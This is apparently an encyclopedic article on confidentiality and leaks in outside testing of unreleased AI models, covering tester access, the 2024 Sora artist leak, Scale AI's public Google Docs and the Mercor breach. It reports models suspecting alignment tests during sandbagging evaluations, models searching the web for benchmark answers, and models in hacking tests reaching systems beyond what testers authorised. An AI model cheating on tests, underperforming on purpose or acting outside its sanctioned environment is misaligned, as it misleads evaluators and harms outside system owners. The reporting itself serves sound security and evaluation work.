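# Leaks and confidentiality in outside testing of unreleased AI models

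## What outside testers are given and what can leak

In outside testing, people who do not work for an AI model's developer try the model out, measure what it can do or attack its protections. Much of this happens before the public can use the model. Testers need a working connection to the model, often a version with its protections off, and sometimes internal documents, all of which the developer otherwise guards. Since late 2024 some of these things have leaked, and in a few tests the model itself has reached computers it was not supposed to access.

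### Why developers let outsiders in

A developer that is the only tester of its own model may miss what it does not expect to find. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe this as a problem of false negatives, meaning dangerous abilities that go undetected. Outsiders bring different methods and expertise, and governments and customers have more reason to believe a safety claim that someone else has checked. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks signatories to give outside evaluators appropriate access.

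Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave a further reason in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company wants to answer publicly for its decisions but will not publish everything behind them, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. So it shows the material to evaluators, who report their conclusions. Evaluators therefore stand in for the public, and they hold material the company thinks too risky to publish.

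OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has worked with outside testers since the launch of GPT-4, and in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) it sorted their assessments into three forms:

- **Independent evaluations.** An outside team applies its own methods to the model. For GPT-5 such teams looked at deception, hacking and long stretches of unsupervised work, among other things.
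- **Methodology reviews.** Outsiders check the company's tests instead of running their own. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, because few outsiders had the equipment to repeat its large worst-case experiments. The reviewers' comments led it to change the procedure.
- **Expert probing.** Specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and answer surveys about it. One panel worked through biological scenarios and scored how much the model would help a novice.

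OpenAI treats red teaming, in which people test a model's safeguards by trying to make it misbehave, as a separate activity. What the company shares depends on the type of testing. Someone reviewing its methodology mostly needs internal results, while an expert probing the model needs access to it and few documents.

### Who the testers are

Independent evaluators are research organisations, many of them nonprofits, that specialise in measuring AI models. METR is best known for estimating the length of tasks that models can complete, and Apollo Research for testing whether models scheme against their developers. METR's access is unusually broad. In the pilot exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information about how they used and monitored those models.

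Testers' access has also grown longer. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo and the UK government's institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff are to work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, also covers METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Giving more people longer access should improve assessments, but it also leaves more time for something to leak.

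Governments run their own testing institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it models with safeguards reduced or removed. Officials from other parts of government may take part in the evaluations, so access can extend beyond the institute's staff.

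Evaluation vendors are companies that developers pay to test models for abilities such as dangerous hacking. A vendor can work for several competing developers at once. Irregular, an Israeli-founded security company, tested models for Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that one fault in Irregular's testing affected all four.

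Developers also recruit individuals. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers. They had access to successive versions of the model for several months, according to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). Invited early users have a looser role. They may be artists trying out a video generator, or safety researchers like those OpenAI invited to apply for access to its next models in *Early access for safety testing*. Applications for that programme closed in January 2025. A hundred people working on separate computers are presumably harder to supervise than one organisation with a security team.

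Labelling vendors hire people, often in large numbers, to write, rate or check the data that developers use to train and evaluate models. These workers may see a model's draft answers, along with instructions and project documents that show what the developer wants the model to learn. Charnock and colleagues would tell evaluators about a developer's data contractors only at the fullest of their three levels of disclosure, but the contractors' own staff have that information from doing the job.

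### What they receive

Most testers reach a model through an access token, a secret string that their software sends with each request (METR calls it an API key). The developer runs the model on its own computers and sends back only the model's answers. Depending on the agreement, the token may give testers access to the finished model or to a checkpoint, a version saved partway through training. A checkpoint can behave quite differently from the product the public eventually gets.

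Some access tokens give testers a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. Testers want it because when an ordinary model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, they can't tell whether it lacks the ability or is only refusing. Developers can also switch off classifiers, the separate programs that screen requests and answers. Unlike an early version of a product, both kinds of access stay sensitive after launch because the public never receives them.

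Testers may also read the model's written reasoning, the steps it writes out before answering, which developers often hide from customers. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when led to think that a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, versus none of the comparison samples. A tester who saw only the answers would have missed this and been more reassured than the evidence justified.

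The remaining material is information about the model and the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) lists selected internal evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents explaining why OpenAI considers a model safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's list for embedded assessors, which includes source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

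In a security report, METR (2026) ranked what it holds by sensitivity. Published results rank lowest, followed by access to public models. Unreleased models, hidden reasoning and models without their usual safeguards come next. Details of architecture and training, release dates and internal incidents rank highest, so METR guards some facts, such as release dates, more closely than the use of an unreleased model.

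Before receiving any of this, the tester normally signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the signer to reveal information it defines as confidential. OpenAI requires its outside assessors to sign one, and its contracts also give it a say over what they publish. An NDA gives the developer a legal claim against a signer who breaks it, but it does not stop someone who never signed from stealing the information.

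### Cancellable access and a copy of the weights

The model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer, retrain it to stop refusing requests, and pass it on. No one can recall a leaked copy. A leaked access token is much easier to contain, because the model never leaves the developer's servers and the developer can cancel the token.

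Stolen access can go unnoticed. In March 2026 attackers took a token from a METR researcher's badly protected web application and used it for three weeks, running up about $600,000 worth of model use. The token gave access only to public models. The theft was hard to spot because METR's staff were used to heavy traffic and strange error messages from their own evaluations. The developer had also donated the credits, so there was no bill to reveal the theft and no spending limit to stop it. METR has since added alerts for unusual use. Holding such tokens also makes testers a target. In May a group probed METR's systems, possibly seeking access to frontier models, but did not get in as far as METR could tell.

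Testers would learn more from the weights themselves and could do better audits, but giving them the weights might let the model leak. To reduce that risk, *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* proposes guarded reading rooms like those intelligence agencies use, where visitors hand in their phones at the door. Charnock and colleagues favour visits to the developer's premises, or interfaces that let a tester examine a model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Even through such an interface, a tester who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word may be able to work out details of its size and design, and with the deepest access perhaps even recover some of the weights.

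The think tank RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights. Irregular describes the top two as meant to hold off highly sophisticated attackers, including nation-states.

### Four kinds of loss

**Strangers gain use of the model.** This happens when a tester shares an access token or a thief copies one. The developer is harmed most directly, because it pays for the computing and loses control over who sees its product first. If the model is helpful-only or very good at hacking, the public is at risk as well. Cancelling the token ends the strangers' access, but they keep anything they have already made with the model, such as a video or working attack code.

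**Documents or data get out.** The developer can take a file down, but anyone who has read it may have kept a copy. The leak can also harm a vendor's other clients and workers whose personal details the vendor keeps. How long the harm lasts depends on the contents. A release date stops being sensitive after the release and the owner can change a password, but a person cannot change a date of birth. Outsiders may not have read an exposed file. In May 2026 a bug in METR's public transcript viewer left some sensitive model data within reach of outsiders. A security researcher reported the bug and METR fixed it. METR found no sign that the attackers then probing its systems had taken anything, though this does not prove that nobody did.

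**Findings can leak without a file being shared**, since a tester can let a result slip in conversation. METR (2026) described its confidentiality rules, which give each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and limit knowledge of its abilities, its testing schedule and even its developer to the researchers directly involved. Staff learn that they can give away information by saying "we don't have access to that one", which lets others narrow the possibilities, or by betting on a public prediction market.

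A leak may spoil the surprise of the developer's release or damage its reputation, and the tester may lose the developer's trust. Nobody can take back a leaked finding, though it often becomes outdated once the model is released. It is much less clear whether the public loses anything. If the finding is that a model is dangerous, people outside the company may be better off knowing it. A working method for getting around a model's safeguards, however, helps attackers until the developer fixes the weakness.

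**The model acts outside the test environment**, the computers and network in which the test is supposed to stay. This harms the owners of outside systems, who never agreed to take part, even if nothing confidential leaks. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) reported two such incidents, both in hacking tests that used lowered safeguards. In one, Irregular's test computers were connected to the internet by mistake. In the other, UK AISI had connected its computers on purpose so that the models could fetch tools as a real attacker would. It later counted 19 events in which models from OpenAI and another developer had gone beyond what it had authorised.

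UK AISI's monitoring detected the activity three days after the evaluation began, and its staff contained it within about an hour. Stopping a model is usually easier than undoing what it did, because the tester can shut down the machines and the developer can cut off access. If the model has broken into a real website, the testers can tell the owner and help fix the vulnerability, but someone else's data has already been exposed.

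## Artists publish access to Sora, November 2024

On Tuesday 26 November 2024, a group of artists put up a web page that let anyone use Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which the company had not yet released. OpenAI had invited them to try the model early, and they shared their access as a protest. The page worked for about three hours. The artists also posted a letter explaining their reasons, and several signed their names, which most leakers don't do.

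### The early users

OpenAI showed Sora, which makes short videos from written descriptions, in February 2024 but kept it from the public for most of the year. TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s Sora video generator appears to have leaked* cites the company's product chief, Kevin Weil, who said OpenAI held it back because the model needed more work, the company had to sort out safety problems such as impersonation, and it needed more computing power.

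In the meantime, OpenAI gave visual artists, designers and filmmakers free access to Sora. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that more than 300 early users in over 60 countries sent the model more than 500,000 requests in nine months, an average of about six a day each.

OpenAI ran its red teaming separately from the artists' programme, with specialists in nine countries who tried to get round Sora's safeguards. The protesters wrote that OpenAI had promised them the roles of "early testers, red teamers and creative partners", so the difference between the two programmes may not have been clear to everyone in them.

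### Three hours on Hugging Face

The group called itself Sora PR Puppets. It built its page on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and host small web applications. A visitor typed a description of a scene, and the page sent it to OpenAI's servers with the testers' credentials. The servers generated the video and sent it back. Clips could run for ten seconds at up to 1080p.

The page probably opened around 9 a.m. US Eastern time. The protesters (Elwes, Akten and colleagues) wrote in *Dear Corporate AI Overlords* that OpenAI had shut down early access after three hours, and TechCrunch found the page no longer working at 12:01 p.m.

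Word spread quickly on X during the morning, and one user urged others to hurry because OpenAI could shut the page down at any time. The queue was already long when TechCrunch's reporter tried it, though other people had managed to make clips, most of them with OpenAI's watermark. Visitors made 217 videos in all, according to *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (2024) by Jake Elwes, an artist who helped to organise the letter. That is a little more than one video a minute, and far fewer than the requests an average early user had made over the whole programme.

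OpenAI would not at first confirm to The Verge that the leak was genuine, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Generator is Leaked Online by Angry Artists* (2024). By late afternoon, Goldman's *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (2024) quoted a spokesperson saying the company had "temporarily paused user access while we look into this". The pause apparently covered every early user, including those not involved in the protest. The group was anonymous that morning but began adding members' names to the page during the day.

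TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers* places the leak late on Tuesday and the shutdown on Wednesday morning. That can't be right, since Goldman's article about the shutdown is timestamped 5 p.m. on Tuesday.

### Why cancelling access was enough

The artists gave the public access to Sora without leaking its code or the model itself. Artnet wrongly reported that they had leaked the code, and several headlines said they had leaked the model. The group's Hugging Face account page, *PR Puppets*, lists one web application and no models or datasets. The AI developer Tibor Blaho read the application's code and found that it called OpenAI's own service with fixed credentials, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). Dullaart, an artist who supported the protest, also wrote that the group had opened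 access to the model without releasing it.

Sora never left OpenAI's computers, so the page stopped working once the company stopped accepting the testers' credentials. A copy of the page would also have needed working credentials. One user on X suggested copying it anyway, but added that his own attempt had failed. Goldman noted the same day that a leak of Sora's code and weights would have been far more serious.

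The leak permanently exposed a little information about Sora. The page's code showed that Sora came in several versions and that this one was probably a faster variant called "turbo". It also listed preset styles and hinted at functions that OpenAI had not shown. These details might have been of slight interest to a competitor for the two weeks before OpenAI launched Sora Turbo.

The watermarks suggest that the strangers also got a version with its protections on, and OpenAI's filters would normally have run on its own servers for all users. Earlier in 2024, OpenAI had let red-teamers test Sora without the safeguards meant for the finished product. Publishing credentials for that version would have been much worse, since people could have used it to make sexual deepfakes or fake news footage.

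The fix took access away from some 300 people because of what a few had done. OpenAI did not explain why it cut off everyone. At noon it may not have known whose credentials the page was using, or it may have worried that other artists would do the same.

### The complaints and OpenAI's reply

The protesters' main charge was that OpenAI was using them for publicity under the guise of testing. They called this "art washing", meaning that the company was using artists' reputations to present its product as useful to artists. They wrote that hundreds of people were finding bugs, giving feedback and experimenting without pay for a company valued at $150 billion. In return, OpenAI offered a competition whose few winners would have their Sora films screened, which the group considered paltry compared with the publicity OpenAI gained. Testers also needed OpenAI's approval before sharing any video.

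The artists were not against AI in art, and pointed out that OpenAI probably wouldn't have invited them if they were. They wanted the company to be more open and to support artists beyond publicity events. They also recommended several open-source video generators, which artists can run and modify themselves.

OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix responded in statements to several newspapers and websites. He said that hundreds of artists had shaped Sora's development and that participation was voluntary, with no requirement to give feedback or use the tool. He added that the company had been glad to give them free access and would continue to support them through grants and events. OpenAI told TechCrunch that the artists' only obligations were to use Sora responsibly and not to share confidential details while it was in development. It did not define "responsibly" or specify which details it considered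 confidential.

If OpenAI's account of the terms is accurate, it was right that nobody had to work for it, but it gained from the artists' use of Sora even if they filed no bug reports. The company wrote in its system card that it had drawn some of the prompts for its safety evaluations from early users' data. Artists' comments on the visible watermark also informed its decision to let paying users download videos without one. Whether this amounts to unpaid labour depends on whether free use of an unreleased tool is fair compensation.

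Domus' *We tested Sora, the AI that creates videos with ChatGPT* (2024), an article by another of the early artists, calls the terms "more than fair". The writer had used Sora for free, had travelled at OpenAI's expense and had no obligation to report bugs or promote the company. The prizes were low, at around $1,500, but entering the competition was optional and the exposure was worth more to someone who was not famous. The writer shared many of the group's views and wanted all generative AI to be open source, but found the group's advice to use open-source tools hard to follow, because professional work with them takes hardware and skills that many artists don't have.

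The accounts conflict on whether artists needed OpenAI's approval to publish their outputs. The protesters wrote that every output needed the company's permission, while the artist in Domus remembered being free to publish anything that respected intellectual property. OpenAI did not address the point directly, though its statement that artists had only two obligations fits the Domus version better. The terms may have changed over nine months or differed between artists, and settling the question would require the agreements themselves. The musician André Allen Anjos, a tester who was not among the protesters, told the Washington Post that he had signed an NDA that limited what he could say, according to Tech.co's *Artists Leak OpenAI Sora Model in Protest at “Unpaid Labor”* (2024).

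### Who took part

The Washington Post put the number of protesters at about 20, a figure that Tech.co and Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest* repeated. That would be perhaps one early user in fifteen. The letter lists 17 names, some of them duos or collectives, and also mentions "other anonymous Sora testers". C21Media noted that nobody outside the group knew how many people had carried out or backed the leak.

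Elwes credits himself and an anonymous "hacktivist" with organising the letter and lists more than a dozen others, three of them anonymous, as its editors. He does not say whose credentials the page used, and some of the editors may not have worked on the code.

After the shutdown, the group invited the public to sign the same letter as the people who had shared access. Anyone could add a name without having used Sora, and signing a letter breaks no agreement with OpenAI, so these later signatures are evidence of sympathy, not of involvement in sharing access.

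The other testers' feelings are harder to judge. Anjos said that most were excited to be involved, and heise online's *Criticism of OpenAI* reports that he called the critics a small minority. He may well be right, but an NDA that limited what he could say presumably limited unhappy testers too, so their silence is weak evidence either way.

### After the leak

OpenAI had called the pause temporary but gave no end date. According to the system card, its red-teamers had access to Sora "continuing into December 2024", so their work either resumed quickly or never stopped. It is unclear whether the artists regained access before the launch.

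On 9 December, 13 days after the leak, OpenAI opened Sora to paying ChatGPT subscribers in many countries, though not in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) presents the faster Turbo version as the product. This version offered videos of up to 20 seconds, twice the limit on the protest page. The leak seems unlikely to have brought the launch forward, because reports of a coming faster version were already circulating and 13 days is very little time to prepare a public release. The system card thanks the early artists and does not mention the protest.

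The press reported no legal action against the group, though Tech.co raised the possibility that artists who broke an NDA could face a legal dispute. When Artnet asked whether they feared repercussions, the group declined to answer. Elwes described the penalty as self-imposed, saying they decided to "burn their tokens", giving up the model and any future OpenAI programme. Losing the model, at least, was a small sacrifice, since anyone could soon buy a subscription. The artist in Domus was unimpressed that the group had enjoyed the benefits for months and pulled out only a few weeks before the release.

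On 9 December, Elwes also gave a broader justification than the one in the letter, asking why artists should respect OpenAI's intellectual property if OpenAI did not treat theirs as off limits. This is an objection to how the company builds its models, so better terms for testers would not address it.

OpenAI kept working with artists, and in March 2025 it was still showcasing members of the early group in *Sora Alpha Artists* (2025). It released Sora 2 and an app that September, again by limited invitation at first. In March 2026 the company announced that it would close Sora, citing the need to focus and growing demand for computing power, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). The website and app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the end date for the API, which lets other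 software use the model. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* has since reported on a plan to bring it back.

### Grievance and shared tokens

It seems largely true that OpenAI treated some artists badly and they took revenge. The group made no money from the leak and knew it would lose its access, so it is hard to see another motive. Grievance may have been necessary for this leak, but it was clearly not sufficient, because only 20 or so of the roughly 300 people in the programme protested. The artist in Domus agreed with much of the letter and thought the prizes were low, but still would not join.

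The group could have aired its grievances by publishing only the letter. It probably shared its access as well to attract attention. A letter from 20 artists about the terms of a test programme would have received modest coverage, whereas a working link to one of the year's most anticipated AI products drew coverage around the world. The link would also attract the most interest just before the launch, when many people wanted to use Sora and few could.

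If the artists published access because of how they were treated, developers should treat testers better. They could pay them, define what is confidential, and let them criticise the programme in public. Allowing criticism may matter most, because a tester whose contract forbids it breaks the contract by publishing even a polite letter, and then has less reason not to leak access as well. It is unclear whether this happened with Sora, since neither the letter nor Elwes's account mentions any earlier attempt to raise the complaints with OpenAI. I expect such changes would reduce the number of angry testers at little cost, but they would not deter someone who objects to the company itself, as some of this group seem to have done.

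Twenty people could open Sora to everyone because OpenAI's servers accepted any request that carried an artist's access token, whoever sent it. Without working tokens, the group could have posted its letter and some of its own videos, but nobody else could have made any. A developer can make tokens harder to share by accepting them only from a tester's own computer, capping daily use, or watching for sudden jumps in use. The artists described their access as "free and unlimited", so OpenAI may not have set a cap.

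How much an alarm would have helped depends on how many tokens the group used, which nobody has published. If a single token served every visitor, 217 videos in three hours would have stood out against an average of six requests a day. Spread across 20 testers' tokens, the same traffic would have been about 11 videos each, which could pass for ordinary heavy use. It is also unclear whether OpenAI issued the artists tokens for use in their own software or the group extracted credentials from an ordinary login. TechCrunch presumed that the credentials came from the early-access system. If the group extracted them from a login, giving artists only a website would not have prevented the leak. No technical control stops a tester from entering a friend's requests by hand, but that would not have produced a public queue.

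The quick shutdown is weak evidence that OpenAI was good at spotting misuse, because the protesters publicized what they were doing. The thieves who took METR's token in 2026 kept quiet and had access for three weeks. A disgruntled artist who passed a token to a few friends might have gone unnoticed until the launch.

Of the two remedies, I would put more weight on controlling the tokens. A developer with 300 testers can't know which 20 will turn against it. Vetting would probably have missed these artists, who had no evident reason to harm the company and had used Sora for months without incident. Better terms are still worth offering for the testers' sake. Giving each tester a separate token and recording who holds it would also let the developer cut off the people involved without interrupting everyone else's work.

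## Scale AI's client documents on public Google Docs, June 2025

On 24 June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, an American labelling vendor, had kept confidential material from Google, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Scale used the documents to instruct a very large number of freelancers and, unlike the Sora artists, did not intend to leak anything.

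According to *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025), Business Insider's reporters reviewed 85 documents totaling thousands of pages. Some were marked "confidential", and some could be edited by strangers.

### What the files held

At least seven of the documents were instruction manuals for work on Google's chatbot, then called Bard. They described Bard's weaknesses, such as complex questions, and how contractors should deal with them. Scale had tried to disguise which client a project belonged to, but not consistently, and some files still had Google's branding.

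The xAI material covered at least 10 projects. One of them, "Project Xylophone", had 700 prompts on many different subjects, meant to make a chatbot better at conversation. Meta's files included labelled audio clips for teaching a chatbot to speak and standards for how expressive it should sound.

The files' value to a competitor depends partly on their age. Google renamed Bard as Gemini in February 2024, so the Bard manuals were probably more than a year old and described faults that Google had since worked on. Xylophone was much more recent. *How Meta's $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up* (Nguyen, 2025) reports that contractors were still assigned to it in June 2025. Even so, 700 prompts are not many for a company that trains large models, and a rival would have learned more from seeing what xAI was trying to improve than from the prompts.

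Scale's own contractors probably had more to lose. The files exposed information about thousands of them. Spreadsheets with titles like "Good and Bad Folks" and "move all cheating taskers" listed contractors' personal Gmail addresses beside labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". Others recorded pay disputes and named people whom Scale had "mistakenly banned". Scale's judgements were therefore sometimes wrong, and a reader could not tell whether someone on a list of cheats belonged there. A fraudster could also have used the addresses and the notes on pay to write convincing emails in Scale's name.

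### Why a labelling vendor has such material

Scale, founded in 2016, began by using large numbers of people to label images and text. Much of its business is now in post-training, in which a developer takes a model already trained on a huge body of text and improves its behaviour with examples and ratings made by people. Some of these people have doctorates, and a single annotation can cost as much as $100. Google spent about $150 million on Scale's services in 2024 and planned to spend about $200 million in 2025, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried in Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025). Scale's total revenue in 2024 was $870 million.

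Clients often give Scale proprietary data and prototype products for this work. Raters can improve a chatbot's answers only if they know what the developer dislikes about them, so the manual has to spell out the model's faults. METR can limit knowledge of an unreleased model to the few researchers working on it, but a labelling vendor has to explain the model's faults to many raters.

That workforce is large and keeps changing. By October 2026, more than 900,000 freelancers were working on Outlier, Scale's platform for this kind of work, according to a Reuters report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026). Projects can also stop without notice, and one contractor told Business Insider they had lost access to several overnight.

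Google Docs lets the owner of a document share it with named accounts or with anyone who has the link. With named accounts, somebody must add each freelancer at the start of a project and remove each one at the end. Scale's contractors used personal Gmail addresses, so the company could not simply limit a document to its own staff accounts. With an open link, a manager can paste one address into a project's instructions and everybody can start work within minutes.

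A public link keeps working for people who have left the project and for anyone they forward it to. The owner can't remove one reader without closing the link to everyone, and gets no reliable list of who has read the document. Contractors called the arrangement "incredibly janky".

Old documents also stay public until someone remembers to restrict access. Nguyen relates that a former employee told Forbes most of Scale's contracts required it to delete a client's data when the work was done. The Bard manuals were still online long after Google had dropped the name. Scale may not have regarded instructions as client data, may still have been using the old files, or may have forgotten them.

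### Would a list of names have been enough?

Closing the links would have kept out strangers but done less about unsuitable people inside the project, and there is some evidence that Scale had many of them.

Inc. magazine obtained internal documents about "Bulba Experts", a Scale programme that was supposed to use specialists to train Google's models, and Landymore summarises its report in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with gibberish, false information and text generated by ChatGPT. A former manager who reviewed contributors' work told Inc. that nobody ran background checks or verified the degrees that clients asked for, and that Scale once moved 800 spammers into the manager's team. Some people Scale caught came back through a VPN, which hides where a user is connecting from. In memos, Scale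 ordered managers to refuse or remove contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela.

Scale disputed the report. A spokesperson said it was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". This addresses the charge that Google received bad data, but not the charge that unvetted people were inside the project, which is the one that matters for confidentiality. Spammers have to open the instructions to get paid, and limiting access to approved accounts would not have kept out someone who came back under a new identity.

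The Inc. documents cover a period that ended more than a year before Business Insider's story, and Scale may have tightened its checks since then. Its later checks on Outlier have drawn the complaint that it watches workers too closely.

### How training documents bear on testing

Most of the 85 documents concerned training. None of the reporting on them mentions safety tests or red-teaming results. The case still matters here because Scale also does outside testing.

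NIST, the US standards agency, calls Scale a "third-party evaluator" in discussing models that cheat on tests. Scale had caught models searching the internet for answers to benchmark questions. When it blocked their access to Hugging Face, which hosts many of those benchmarks, scores fell by about 15%. Test questions lose their value once a model can find them, so a public document is a bad place to keep them.

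Scale was still red-teaming models in November 2026. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) describe trying 1,849 prompts that asked for help with cyberattacks. The leading model with public weights broke the rules on 44% of them. Every closed frontier model did so on under 16%, and the two best on under 1%. If a vendor left a set of prompts like that at a link anyone could open, a developer could train its next model on them and score well without making it any safer. Attackers could also get the prompts and, if the results were attached, would know which ones worked.

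Manuals for raters overlap more directly with test findings. An NDA usually bars evaluators from disclosing the failures they find in an unreleased model. A manual that tells raters what to fix contains the same kind of finding, often about a version the public has not seen, and a vendor may send it to hundreds of people. Revealing Bard's trouble with complex questions was harmless, and anyone using the public chatbot could have noticed it. A manual for safety training would be more sensitive because it might list dangerous requests that the model still answers, which readers could use to misuse the model until the developer fixed them.

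### Scale's response

Scale told Business Insider that it was "conducting a thorough investigation" and had stopped all users from publicly sharing documents from systems it managed. This was the right fix and apparently quick to make, so Scale could probably have made it much earlier. It would not affect copies that readers had saved or documents that managers had created in personal accounts.

No evidence has come out that anyone misused the files, but open links leave little record of who read them. Tampering would be easier to detect, because Google Docs keeps earlier versions and Scale could check them for edits made by anyone outside the project. A malicious edit to a manual could have done real damage, because raters would have followed it and the developer would have trained on the result.

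The exposure was hard to reconcile with what Scale had told its customers six days earlier. In *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, Lennon and Levinson (2025) wrote on Scale's behalf that the company kept each customer's data "securely isolated within our systems". They also cited regular tests by security firms and compliance with SOC 2 (a kind of audit report on a company's controls), ISO 27001 (an international standard for managing information security) and FedRAMP (the US government's approval scheme for cloud services).

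All of this may have been true of the systems the auditors examined. But an audit has a defined scope, and project managers under time pressure can work outside it. A developer choosing a vendor would benefit from knowing where the instructions to workers are kept, which a certificate may not show.

Business Insider also found a spreadsheet from Surge AI, a competitor of Scale, in an open Google Drive folder. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, it listed more than 120 websites that workers could use when writing material to train Anthropic's Claude and more than 50 that they had to avoid, including the New York Times and Reddit. The ban on Reddit was awkward for Anthropic, which Reddit was suing over its use of data. Surge took the file down after Business Insider flagged it. Anthropic said that it had not known the list existed and that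 Surge had written it independently. If so, Anthropic could not have protected the file, however strict its own rules were, because vendors create sensitive documents as well as storing those they receive.

Developers make similar errors when no vendor is involved. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic had left material about an unreleased model in an unsecured data store.

### Meta's stake and the clients who left

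Scale lost work from several large clients in June 2025. Every reported departure came before Business Insider's story about the open documents, and reports of the departures give other reasons.

Earlier that month, Meta had agreed to pay $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale and to hire its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI unit. Wang kept a seat on Scale's board. Competitors of Meta that used Scale feared that Meta would learn their research priorities and plans. Lennon and Levinson promised that Meta would have no access to customers' confidential information and that Wang, like any director, would have to recuse himself from matters where he had a conflict of interest. By then, several clients had begun to leave.

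Five sources told Reuters that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties with the company because of the Meta deal. Three of them said Google had been spreading its work among more vendors for over a year, and that the deal led it to seek a way out of all its key contracts with Scale. Nguyen writes that Google announced the break, but Reuters cited only unnamed sources, and Google declined to comment.

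**Microsoft** was also backing away, according to the same report, which ties this to the deal as well. Microsoft declined to comment.

A single Reuters source said xAI was looking to leave Scale AI. Three contractors gave some support to this, saying their work on Xylophone had stopped since the deal. xAI did not respond to Reuters.

**OpenAI** is the only one of the four that publicly confirmed its decision, and it gave a different reason. A spokesperson said the company had begun winding down its work with Scale before the deal because it needed more specialised data (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* reports that OpenAI also denied being worried about Meta seeing its trade secrets.

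OpenAI's account is mostly convincing, since sources told Forbes and Reuters that the company had begun pulling back months earlier. But just after the deal, OpenAI's finance chief said it intended to keep working with Scale, and within days the company confirmed that it was leaving. The deal may have hastened a decision OpenAI was already moving toward.

No client is on record as leaving because of the open documents. Some may have privately doubted Scale's security, and Google in particular had reason to after Bulba. But the biggest clients were already leaving, worried about what Meta might learn through its stake, so their behaviour can't show how severely developers punish a vendor for careless sharing. Some of the information they wanted to protect was available to anyone with a link.

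Several of Scale's competitors, including Turing and Mercor, gained from the departures. Turing's chief executive said that developers now saw neutrality as essential. Brendan Foody, who runs Mercor, told Reuters that many AI companies wanted to hire their own labellers to keep their data secure. Mercor stood to benefit from this because it builds software for recruiting labellers. Thieves stole data from Mercor the following March. Employing labellers directly removes one company from the chain, but the developer must then run the document system for a large temporary workforce and could be just as careless with it.

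In July 2025, after the June losses, Scale laid off hundreds of people and cut the number of teams in its generative AI division from 16 to five. In an email to staff, it blamed "shifts in market demand" and said it had expanded too fast. A year later it hired Francis deSouza from Google's cloud business as its new chief executive and turned towards selling AI to ordinary companies (Dina, 2026, *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*).

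It is unclear whether the departing clients left for good. Reuters still named Google and OpenAI among Outlier's clients in October 2026. In December, Scale cut dozens more jobs from the team that serves AI developers. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) lists the same two companies among Scale's customers. Journalists may have been repeating an old client list, or the two companies may have kept some projects with Scale. Scale's spokesperson said the company was still investing in the business and referred to its "AI lab" customers without naming any.

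## The Mercor breach, March 2026

In March 2026, hackers stole data from Mercor, one of the labelling vendors that gained business when clients left Scale AI. They got in through LiteLLM, a free software component that thousands of other companies also used. On 30 March the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of Mercor's data, and the next day Mercor confirmed a security incident.

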